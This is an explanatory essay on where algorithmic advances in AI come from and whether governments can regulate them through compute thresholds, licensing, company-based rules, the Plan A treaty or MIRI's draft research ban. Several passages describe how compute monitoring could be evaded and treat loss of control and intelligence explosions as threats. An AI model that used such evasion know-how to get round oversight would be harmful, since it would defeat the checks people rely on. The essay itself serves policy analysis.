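# Where notable algorithmic advances in AI originate, and whether regulation can target them

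## What an algorithmic advance is and where a rule could reach it

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) can build a more capable model by buying more chips and running them for longer, or by finding a new method that gets more out of the chips they have. Such a method is called an algorithmic advance. It may be a new model design, a new training procedure, or a better way of choosing data or running the hardware. Algorithmic progress is the combined effect of these advances over time. Researchers often express it as the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of capability. A newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of several each year, with wide uncertainty.

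Where these methods come from matters to governments because many proposals for regulating AI work through computing power. Chips are expensive physical objects that an inspector can count, while a method can fit in a few pages of text. A rule aimed at the handful of companies with very large computers also affects how fast methods improve if those companies find nearly all the important ones, but it leaves most of that work untouched if small teams find them on modest machines.

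### Computing power and the stages of training

"Compute", the usual shorthand for computing power, covers two quantities. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Hardware capacity is the number of operations per second an organisation's chips can perform, measured in FLOP/s. Five of Nvidia's H100 chips have a combined capacity of about 5×10^15 FLOP/s. At full speed they would take 23 days to perform 10^22 operations, and a thousand H100s would take less than three hours.

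Research can use many operations on little hardware, or few operations on a lot of hardware. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated both quantities for 36 methods behind two open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The experiments that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, took about 4×10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Developing ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's memory over many chips, took a negligible number of operations because it leaves the mathematical result unchanged and its inventors needed no full training run to check it. But they tested it on hardware with roughly 600 times the capacity of the Transformer machine.

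Training begins with pretraining, in which a language model works through trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts its parameters to predict each next token better. The standard measure of success is the pretraining loss, which Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever earned a reward. The model learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant at this stage. For example, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens, then used worked examples and reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, and finally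 trained a single model to imitate the specialists.

Models can be improved further after training ends. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques such as teaching a finished model to use a web browser, and found that the additional training typically cost less than 1% of the original. Most attempts to measure algorithmic progress, including Barnett's, leave out these later stages. This omission is serious because Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a marked acceleration to 2024, about when frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the highest capability then available) began using reinforcement learning in earnest.

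### Kinds of advance

The Transformer is an advance in architecture, the layout of the calculations inside a model. It displaced the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a text in sequence and carries a running summary forward. In a Transformer, each token can draw directly on the tokens before it, and chips can process many positions at once.

Other advances don't change the architecture. An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors during training into changes to its parameters, and a better one, such as Muon, gets the model to the same loss in fewer operations. Data methods determine what text the model is trained on, for example by removing duplicated lines from web pages. Epoch AI's post suggests that better data may account for most of the recent gains, though its author is not sure that the numbers support this.

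Developers use a scaling rule to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more data. They relied on a rule from 2020 that put too much of the budget into model size. In 2022 the "Chinchilla" study showed that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. This correction required no new component, but it allowed every developer who had followed the old rule to train a better model for the same money.

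Systems techniques concern how chips carry out the work. FlashAttention, from 2022, rearranges one of the Transformer's main calculations so that the chip reads and writes slow memory less often. The answer is the same and the number of operations hardly changes, but training finishes sooner.

### Measuring an advance

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured progress by holding performance fixed at the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and counting the operations needed to train later designs to the same accuracy. The most efficient design, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half the operations per pass, a 44-fold saving in all. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress both this way and by holding compute fixed and measuring how much capability rises.

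For a single method, the usual unit is the compute-equivalent gain, a term from Davidson and colleagues. They wanted to compare techniques that different researchers had tested on different benchmarks, where five points on one test may mean far more than five points on another. The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model by the old method with compute C, used as efficiently as possible, and record its performance.
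2. Train a model with the new method and the same C, and record its performance.
3. Estimate C′, the compute with which the old method would match the second model.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the new method reaches with 10^22 FLOP what the old one reached with 3×10^22, the gain is 3.

The number holds only for a particular task. Teaching a model to use a calculator may be worth a twentyfold increase in training compute on an arithmetic test and nothing on a translation test. The number may also hold only at a particular scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the gain as a function of training compute, f(C), where the new method needs only C/f(C) to match what the old method achieves with C.

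A little algebra shows how the gain can depend on scale. Suppose that the reducible part of the loss falls as a·C^(−α) under the old method and as b·C^(−β) under the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β).

When the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same for everybody. When the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with compute, and the method is a scale-dependent advance. With exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, for instance, the gain becomes ten times larger for every 100,000-fold increase in C.

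The Transformer's advantage seems to grow with scale. In small experiments, Gundlach and colleagues found that it was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Their much larger figures for 2023 models are extrapolated from runs many thousands of times smaller, so it is more certain that the advantage grows than by how much. If they are right, a researcher with a small computer could test a very valuable method and see little benefit.

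Compute-equivalent gain also misses improvements that do not save operations. By this measure, FlashAttention provides almost no gain, although it saves time and energy on every run.

### Three senses of "originate"

An organisation can originate an advance by stating the idea first, by showing that it works at large scale, or by building it into a leading model. Different people did each of these in Muon's short history.

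Keller Jordan and six co-authors described the Muon optimiser in 2024. It came out of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each training step produces a matrix of proposed changes, M, which can be factored as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strength of the change in each direction. Muon replaces M with an approximation of UVᵀ, which gives every direction roughly the same strength, so a few dominant ones cannot crowd out the rest. On the project's code page, *Muon optimizer*, Jordan reported over 30% more learning per training example for less than 3% extra running time. The page also links Muon to Shampoo, an older optimiser, so even the first statement of an idea can be hard to date.

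Nobody yet knew whether Muon would work on large models. A team from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and the University of California, Los Angeles, tested this in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025). At first, Muon's advantage over AdamW, the standard optimiser, shrank as models and datasets got larger, and some parameters kept growing. The team added weight decay, which pulls parameters back towards zero at each step, and adjusted the size of each update to the shape of its matrix. In tests on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, the corrected Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's training FLOP, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.9. The scaling exponents fitted for the two optimisers were almost equal (0.052 and 0.054), so the gain barely depends on scale within that range. The team then used Muon to train a model of 16 billion parameters.

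The setting also affects how the optimisers compare on training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win* (2026) compares Muon and AdamW on small models, and AdamW came out ahead on language because Muon's calculations took up more than half of the training time. Liu and colleagues put that share at 1% to 3% in large-scale training.

DeepSeek then used Muon to train V4-Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model that it said was three to six months behind the best closed models. In its report, DeepSeek credits both Jordan's group and Moonshot's. The PyTorch project, which develops a widely used AI software library, also lists Moonshot's own Kimi K2 and two Zhipu AI models among those trained with Muon.

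So Muon's originator is a small group of researchers, Moonshot, or several Chinese model developers, depending on what "originator" means. A regulator trying to slow Muon's adoption in leading models could have identified the model developers in advance much more easily than the researchers. Tallies of inventors need the same distinction. Barnett's compute estimates mostly cover the paper that introduced each method, and Barnett warns that proving a method at scale often takes far more compute.

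### Four points at which a rule can act

A government can regulate the training run, the company, the research or the use of the finished system.

Rules on training runs vary in strictness. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin, such as reporting the run to a regulator. Licensing goes further and requires official permission before a company develops or releases a model. A compute cap limits the operations or hardware that anyone may use. Barnett's example caps are a budget of 10^21 FLOP a month and a ceiling of 5,000 trillion operations per second, about five H100 chips. The original Transformer experiments would have stayed under both. ZeRO would have stayed within the monthly budget but used ten times the permitted hardware.

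Algorithmic advances weaken any fixed compute threshold. A law that applies above 2×10^22 FLOP covers a model that needs 3×10^22 FLOP to train. Once someone finds a method that cuts the required compute by a factor of three, a developer can train an equally capable model with 10^22 FLOP, and the law no longer applies.

A company-based rule, also called entity-based regulation, applies to developers based on features such as their revenue or research spending. Its duties can extend to everything the company does, including experiments and models that it never releases, and they still apply if the company finds a more efficient method. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed requiring risk assessments, audits, and outside evaluators with access like an employee's, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Such a rule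 does not cover a capable team at a company too small to meet its thresholds.

A rule on the research itself would limit which experiments people may run, what they may publish, or how much compute they may use to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, favours limiting compute, arguing that researchers without it cannot find out which of their ideas work. Amodei's list also includes an item of this type, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI.

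Downstream regulation covers the sale, deployment and use of AI, but not its development. A duty on hospitals to check an AI system's diagnoses applies whether its model was trained with 10^22 FLOP or a thousand times more, and regardless of who invented the optimiser. Downstream rules can also account for improvements that users add after release, which a rule on the original training run would not cover. But they apply only once somebody puts a system to use, and a developer may hold a dangerous model for months before that.

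Three positions on regulation follow from these choices. The first is that governments should regulate the few developers with very large computers, because those developers discover, or at least prove and deploy, the methods that matter most. The second is that governments should restrict the research itself, because better methods will otherwise bring dangerous capabilities within reach of computers too small to monitor. The third is that governments should regulate how people and companies use AI, because harm occurs in use and methods are too hard to contain. Their supporters part on these questions:

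- Which organisations produced the advances in use today?
- How much computing power does it take to discover an advance, and how much to prove it?
- How quickly does a method spread from one organisation to others?
- Do existing thresholds and licensing schemes cover the organisations that originate advances?
- May a government restrict an algorithm, which is a piece of knowledge, and could it enforce the restriction?
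- What changes once AI systems do much of the research?

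## The case for regulating the few developers with large computers

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 12,000 H100 chips for 100 days at full speed, and more in practice, because chips rarely run at full speed. Few organisations own or can rent that much hardware, and those that do cannot easily hide the building or the electricity it draws. Supporters of regulating these organisations accept that a regulator can't predict which method will matter next, but they want it to watch the large computers because they think a new method becomes dangerous only when somebody runs it on one.

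### Computing power as a lever

Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the standard argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that computing power is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI, mainly data and algorithms, because governments can detect it, measure it and deny access to it, and because only a handful of companies supply it.

Detection is furthest along. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they bill for it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates these records as ready for regulators to use now. Ansari also reports that classifiers using power, network and chip-usage readings distinguished AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on customers who disguise their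 work. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) extends the argument to treaties, because inspectors can monitor data centres more easily than data or algorithms.

Governments can also block chip shipments, as the United States has done with advanced chips bound for China since October 2022, but they can't take back a published method. Only a few companies design AI chips, and only a few factories make them. The most advanced factories depend on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

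In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend using a compute threshold as a first filter, not as a measure of risk. A model above the threshold gets closer scrutiny, such as capability tests and a risk assessment, and the results help decide what precautions the developer must take. The filter's main advantage is that it can be applied before training, because a developer knows roughly how many operations a run will take before it starts. Capability tests have to wait until the model exists. In *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the Institute for Law & AI calls thresholds imperfect but "one of the best options available to identify potentially high-risk models".

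A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as methods improve, so *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold, guided by tests. If a developer matched last year's best models with a third of the compute, the panel could cut the threshold to a third of its previous level.

Cheaper chips and bigger budgets, however, bring more models over any fixed compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise that threshold to 10^26. Raising it keeps the list of regulated developers short, but a regulator who wants to keep covering the same level of capability has to lower it. Anyone who wants rules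 for only a few developers must therefore believe that the serious danger moves with the frontier, and that last year's worrying capability has become tolerable by the time smaller developers reach it, perhaps because defences have caught up.

Reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through problems step by step, further weakens the link between compute and capability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. If reasoning training keeps adding this much capability per operation, a future model could stay well below a compute threshold and still outperform the models its designers had in mind.

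OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that AI companies instead adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss falls whether a company buys more chips or finds a better pretraining method, so a loss limit would not become outdated the way a FLOP limit does. But as Kaplan notes in a reply that disclosed Anthropic's loss curve, pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A loss limit would therefore miss the same gains that worry Epoch AI.

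Developers could also manipulate the count. They report their own figures, and Ansari finds that none of the EU, the US and the UK has an independent technical means of checking them. A company might train a small model to imitate a large one, or split a run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees all of it. Each provider can add up a customer's chip-hours, issue warnings as the total nears the threshold, and verify the customer's identity. This works when the customer uses only one provider, but catching a split run requires providers to pool their records. Meters built into the chips would be harder to evade. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be in enough chips.

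### Licensing

A threshold that only triggers reports lets the developer decide whether to proceed. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues discussed requiring developers to get a licence before deploying, and possibly before training, frontier models, which they defined as highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Developers would have to meet safety standards that include a risk assessment and scrutiny by outside experts, and the regulator could refuse permission. They reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities and thought it might be too heavy a burden for the models of 2023.

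Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes rules at several stages, all based on compute. Developers would submit a risk assessment and seek approval before a training run. Data centres would report how customers use their machines, which would help a regulator notice unapproved runs. The finished model would have to pass a final check before release.

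The closest current proposal in the United States comes from Anthropic, which would itself be covered. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's June 2026 framework, argues that state laws requiring companies to publish their safety practices were worth supporting but that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". In an essay of the same title, Amodei gives the reason as speed, writing that within four years models went from hardly being able to program to doing most of the programming at major AI companies. He bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. According to a summary, *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), independent testers would examine every frontier model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research, and the government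 could block an unsafe release.

Unlike Belfield's scheme, this one lets the government refuse a model's release but not its training. A company could discover a method, train a model with it and use that model internally before the government had any decision to make. Only the test for automated research directly concerns algorithmic progress, and it measures what the model can do rather than how the company built it.

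Critics object that licensing protects incumbents. Established companies can pay for lawyers and testers, and they help write the tests. Anthropic's support for such rules does not ease this suspicion, and neither does OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that the blueprint appeared in the same week that OpenAI's chief executive met congressional leaders.

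Supporters reply that a high threshold exempts everyone who cannot afford a frontier run. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the 10^26 FLOP run described above would cost nearly $60 million even with the chips running at full speed, and a company with that budget can pay for testing. This is a good reply while the threshold is high. But if regulators cut the threshold by a factor of 100 to keep up with algorithmic progress, a covered run might cost $600,000, and the added cost of an audit could stop a small company from training the model.

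### Rules triggered by the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made the fullest case for company-based rules in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in 2025. One trigger they suggest is a company's yearly spending on AI research and development, with a billion dollars as an illustrative threshold. They argue that many of the risks arise from a company's conduct, such as how well it secures its research or what it does with unreleased models, and that a rule about one model's training run is poorly suited to addressing those risks.

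Suppose a company runs a thousand experiments of 10^23 FLOP each to compare optimisers and training procedures. Together they use 10^26 FLOP, but each run is a hundred times too small to reach the EU's threshold, so a per-model rule would miss them all. A spending trigger would cover the whole programme, including any method that comes out of it. Cheaper training would probably not take the company below the trigger, because competing companies tend to spend the savings on more research.

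A company could try to stay below the trigger by dividing itself into smaller ones. Lawmakers could respond as tax and competition law often does, by treating companies under common control as one. This approach works less well against a formally independent laboratory that does research under contract, or against a company that books its research costs as product development. Auditors in other industries deal with both problems, though they don't always succeed.

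Relocation is harder to deal with. A government can impose duties on anyone who sells AI services in its market, wherever they are based, and data centres are slow to move. But a foreign developer that sells nothing in the country, or gives its model away, has little to lose by ignoring the rule. An American rule of this kind would have covered neither the small group that described the Muon optimiser, which would not have met a billion-dollar threshold, nor the Chinese companies that built Muon into leading open-weight models. It would, however, cover any large American developer that adopted Muon afterwards.

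### Plan A

A national rule applies only within one country, so the most ambitious version of the position starts with a treaty. *AI 2040*, a scenario subtitled *Plan A* from the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. The group offers the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the scenario's release in July 2026.

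Neither government trusts the other, so the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

1. The two governments take joint control of new chips, and the factories ship only to licensed customers.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for data centres large enough to need a power plant. The project estimates that they could find 98.5%.
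3. They move the chips to data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect.
4. They set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together, at the same rate.

Existing companies would still train the models. A supplement, *AI 2040 transparency plan*, divides their hardware between two kinds of data centre. Inference data centres would run only approved models. Research data centres could also run experiments and train new models, with American and Chinese monitoring of all activity. Nearly all the code, methods and experimental results would be public. Trained parameters and some of the data would stay inside the data centres, with outgoing information limited to about one megabyte per second, which is ample for describing a method.

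According to the supplement, the plan would publish algorithms mainly so that outside experts could check the companies' safety claims, which would lead to better government decisions. The second reason is that openness makes it harder for a company or government to abuse its power. Openness should also weaken the race for better methods, since a company gains little from a discovery that its rivals see immediately. The supplement's case for publication is not based on the fact that inspectors watch every computer big enough to use the algorithms.

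Their "very rough" estimate is that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to hidden projects under full openness. If researchers and their work were kept inside a security boundary and only reviewed reports were allowed out, 47% would still leak, because people come and go and can memorise a method. Forbidding the researchers to leave or communicate would reduce the figure to 14%. They still prefer full openness because they think "poor regulation is more concerning than covert projects".

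The two governments would protect against leaks mainly by having fewer new methods to leak. They would hold back algorithmic progress, banning particular methods if necessary, and let capabilities rise mostly through additional hardware. Plan A therefore also regulates research, but it does so through the monitored data centres and leaves people free to discuss ideas.

A simple calculation shows why this protection matters. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100 times more compute than a hidden project has, and better methods divide the requirement by g each year. The project catches up after ln 100 / ln g years, which is 4.2 years if g is 3 and just over 11 if the treaty holds g down to 1.5. The AI Futures Project's own calculation, for a country that has hidden 1.5% of its compute, gives more than a decade.

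Tom Davidson, one of the researchers behind the compute-equivalent gain, raises the best-developed objection in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. While the treaty holds back algorithms, the stock of chips keeps growing, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By the plan's own estimate, each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times faster. If the treaty collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be 25 times (5²) faster than without the plan. In 2040 it would be roughly 600 times (5⁴) faster, and a process that might have taken a year could take a day. The banned methods would also be public, so a government that broke the agreement could use them at once.

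The plan relies on deterrence to prevent cheating. The United States would put its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's if it detected cheating. Davidson doubts that a government would go through with it. Under the full plan, it would have to decide within days whether to destroy the other country's chip factories and robots as well, expecting to lose its own. By then, these would make up most of the physical economy.

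Davidson would start with the opposite arrangement, freezing the amount of hardware and letting methods improve slowly, because a government can add chips later more easily than it can persuade anyone to destroy them. The drawback is that methods, unlike chips, can leak. In *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the plan's team is interested in a version that mainly limits compute, and thinks it would be easier to enforce. Both sides treat the choice as open, and it depends largely on how far a hidden project could get with leaked methods and few chips.

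### Few places, and visible ones

Any of these designs can work only if important advances come from a small number of places, or at least pass through them before becoming dangerous. Thresholds and licences need only the second, weaker condition. They can still work if a graduate student invents an optimiser, provided that nobody can use it to build a dangerous model without a large computer. If a company-based rule is meant to oversee discovery itself, the discoverers must work for companies large enough for the rule to cover.

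Even the weaker condition fails if someone finds a method that makes a modest machine sufficient. Alexander concedes that agreements like Plan A become impossible once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, because anyone could hide a few such machines. A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies that sudden architectural improvements that work far below frontier compute have been rare, and asks why the plan would make them more common. Their past rarity is a reasonable starting point, but it is weaker evidence about a period in which AI systems do much of the searching for such improvements.

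Regulators must also be able to see inside the places where the advances occur. They can find a data centre from its power supply, but they cannot tell from outside whether its chips are serving customers or testing a new training method. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* opens by acknowledging that "the world can’t see what’s going on inside AI labs". The company proposes to publish how it divides its compute, how much of its research AI performs and how well it oversees its AI agents, and it plans to let outside evaluators verify the numbers from inside the company. These are voluntary measures by one company, and a regulator would need them from all the large developers.

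Kaplan's article of December 4, 2026 made the visibility problem more pressing by disclosing that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used no more than 10^26 FLOP. The next day, in *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong forum user backslashN (2026) called this very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, since unmonitored clusters might soon be big enough to matter. Another user drew the milder conclusion that a pause under Plan A could not last as long as hoped.

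Vladimir Nesov replied that the answer depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. The disclosure covers most of the year's models but may not include the strongest. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3×10^26 FLOP, and that methods found since then would reduce this to about 10^26. A hidden project would then still need the 12,000 chips and 100 days of the opening example, and inspectors would have a fair chance of finding it. Another tenfold improvement in methods would cut this to 1,200 chips, which would fit in a small data centre.

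## The case for restricting the research itself

If better methods keep reducing the amount of hardware that a dangerous model needs, inspectors will eventually be unable to find that hardware. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, conclude that limits on computing power will fail unless governments also limit research on more efficient methods. MIRI's proposal would make it illegal to publish or teach some of these methods, whereas Plan A would leave people free to discuss them.

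Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Their proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would let people keep up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. To give the same protection, that limit would have to drop to about five chips after a year and to one after two and a half years. Eventually home computers would be powerful enough to reach the same capability, and they think it would be wrong to monitor home computers even if governments could.

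Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the Transformer alone cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Another such jump might come with little warning. An approach to AI other than deep learning might need far less compute from the start.

### How governments could lose the option

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks which developments would leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. Barnett, who also estimated the compute for the Transformer and ZeRO, works at MIRI and uses its draft agreement as the model of restraint.

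The argument begins with the difference between training a model and running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The parameters of the top open-weight models fit in about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy has been deleted. Governments therefore have to prevent dangerous models from being trained. Barnett includes among these any model that could substantially help to build a catastrophic one.

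A limit on training compute can do this only if dangerous models need large clusters, which inspectors can monitor, and if every model below the limit is harmless. Better methods undermine both conditions. Barnett lists 15 developments that threaten the option of restraint, and rates how hard each would be to undo:

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and gains from running models for longer; development of catastrophically dangerous models; their release; release of AI that can operate and spread autonomously |
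| Difficult | Untracked existing chips; untracked chip production; training spread over many small sites; failed research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal of verification; weak deterrence |

These ratings are judgements, but the one for algorithmic progress is easy to defend because nobody can take back a published method. Algorithmic progress also worsens other problems on the list. For example, hidden sites that pool their chips need fewer of them after each improvement. Barnett cites estimates of progress from threefold to 60-fold a year, and at the top of that range the 16-chip limit would shrink to one chip in about eight months. Barnett thinks restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research.

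Barnett recommends that governments first track existing chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, develop ways to monitor what chips are doing, require AI companies to report their models' capabilities, and begin talks between the United States and China. Barnett wants them to start early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. These steps would cost little compared with a halt, but none of them limits research, so algorithmic progress, which Barnett thinks is almost impossible to reverse, would continue unslowed while governments prepare.

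### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues wrote their agreement as a treaty of 15 articles, with the United States and China leading a coalition that other countries would join. It sets these limits on training:

- Nobody needs approval for a run of up to 10^22 FLOP.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must submit its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing.
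- Runs above 10^24 FLOP are illegal, apart from exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.
- For models that existed before the agreement, further training above 10^23 FLOP is illegal.

The outright ban begins at a tenth of the European Union's compute threshold, and DeepSeek's V3 model took about three times the permitted amount. Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. Owners could keep using those chips to run existing models.

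Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to train. It also covers methods for training outside monitored facilities, better ways of manufacturing AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. Some of this research would be "controlled" and could continue under monitoring. Countries would have to prevent "banned" research, along with any funding, teaching or publication that helps it. A list of approved techniques reinforces the ban. Someone who discovered a better optimiser could not legally use it in a training run above 10^22 FLOP until officials added it to the list.

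A technical body with a representative from each member country would decide which research is permitted, controlled or banned. In an emergency, its director-general could extend the restrictions immediately, but only for 30 days. After that, the change would need the approval of an executive council that acts only by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either government could block a restriction that the other considered urgent.

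Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers and punish violations. To check on one another, the United States and China would interview people who used to do restricted research, monitor where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. *Article IX* on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book arguing for such a treaty, adds monitoring of researchers' whereabouts. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and asylum. A country could request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but this too requires consensus on the council, so as drafted the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own territory.

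Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for all this does not exist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a gradual route that begins with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Information-sharing and joint tests of verification would come next, and then the limits on training and research.

### Defining the forbidden research

Muon shows how hard it would be to draw the line. It roughly halved the compute needed to train a model, which is seven or eight months of progress at a threefold yearly rate. It is unclear whether that counts as a "dramatic" reduction. If officials decided that it did not, four such methods could all be allowed under the rule, and if their gains combined, they would cut the compute needed 16-fold. If officials decided that it did, the ban would cover much of the ordinary work of making training cheaper.

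The exemption for applied research has a similar problem, because an optimiser developed for a permitted use, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, may work just as well for a general model. *Restricting Dangerous Research*, a paper written for a 2025 research fellowship, contrasts this with nuclear secrecy, where a censor could recognise the critical mass of plutonium on sight, whereas the danger of an AI system often depends on its context. The draft also fits awkwardly with its commentary. Its definition of frontier methods excludes prompting, which does not change a model's parameters, but according to the commentary the research ban should cover better ways of running finished models.

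To deal with this, Scher and colleagues would have the technical body answer researchers' questions and revise the categories, much as an American agency decides which nuclear information is secret. They hope to spare other fields almost entirely but concede that the ban may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". This is workable if the officials are competent and quick, but a researcher could not always tell from the treaty's text whether an experiment was legal. American courts might also strike down such limits, a risk Mark (2025) raises in *Governing AI R&D*.

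### Finding small experiments

Chip monitoring would not detect much of the research. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s running at a realistic speed need about a week to perform 10^22 operations. The same chips could repeat all the operations in the original Transformer experiments in about 42 minutes, and the agreement would let their owner do so without telling anyone.

Verification therefore depends mainly on monitoring people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to building frontier models. About 70,000 people attend the major AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Inspectors could feasibly interview 5,000 people, but that figure counts the people who build frontier models, and a new method can come from someone else, as Muon did. If many important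 methods start outside the large companies, inspectors would need to cover a number of people closer to 70,000.

MIRI's own researchers are unsure about this part of the plan. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) called verifying a research ban "one of our big question marks" and described the proposed checks as a "kitchen sink approach". In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) had already listed algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification. They thought that interviews and whistleblower programmes would probably work, but that most of the other methods they reviewed needed years of development.

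The draft has a second safeguard. If somebody used an illegally discovered method in a larger training run, inspectors would examine the code and treat the unfamiliar technique as evidence of illegal research. This safeguard is valuable, but it lasts only as long as dangerous models require more than the unmonitored hardware. The research ban is meant to keep it that way, so undetected research would gradually weaken the safeguard that makes small violations tolerable.

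Scher also warned that headcounts help only while humans do most of the research. Inspectors would learn little from interviews about a project in which AI systems come up with the ideas and run the experiments. They would then have to monitor what existing models are doing, which the draft tries to avoid. The draft assumes that the models of August 2025 could not contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption looks much weaker now that, by Amodei's account, models do most of the programming at major AI companies.

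### Secrecy and relocation

A ban might also drive the work into secret government programmes. The Soviet Union ran one, Biopreparat, for two decades after signing the 1972 treaty against biological weapons. According to *Restricting Dangerous Research*, it employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of facilities. Soviet scientists also continued genetic engineering during the voluntary pause American researchers called for in 1974, although the pause reduced such work overall.

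MIRI's draft would have a verification system, which the treaty against biological weapons lacked. Barnett adds that a government would struggle to recruit top AI researchers into a secret programme unnoticed, because there are so few of them. This is a good argument that a large project to match the frontier companies would be hard to hide. It is weaker for a small team looking for a different approach to AI. Scher and colleagues admit that such work might need only a few researchers and common hardware.

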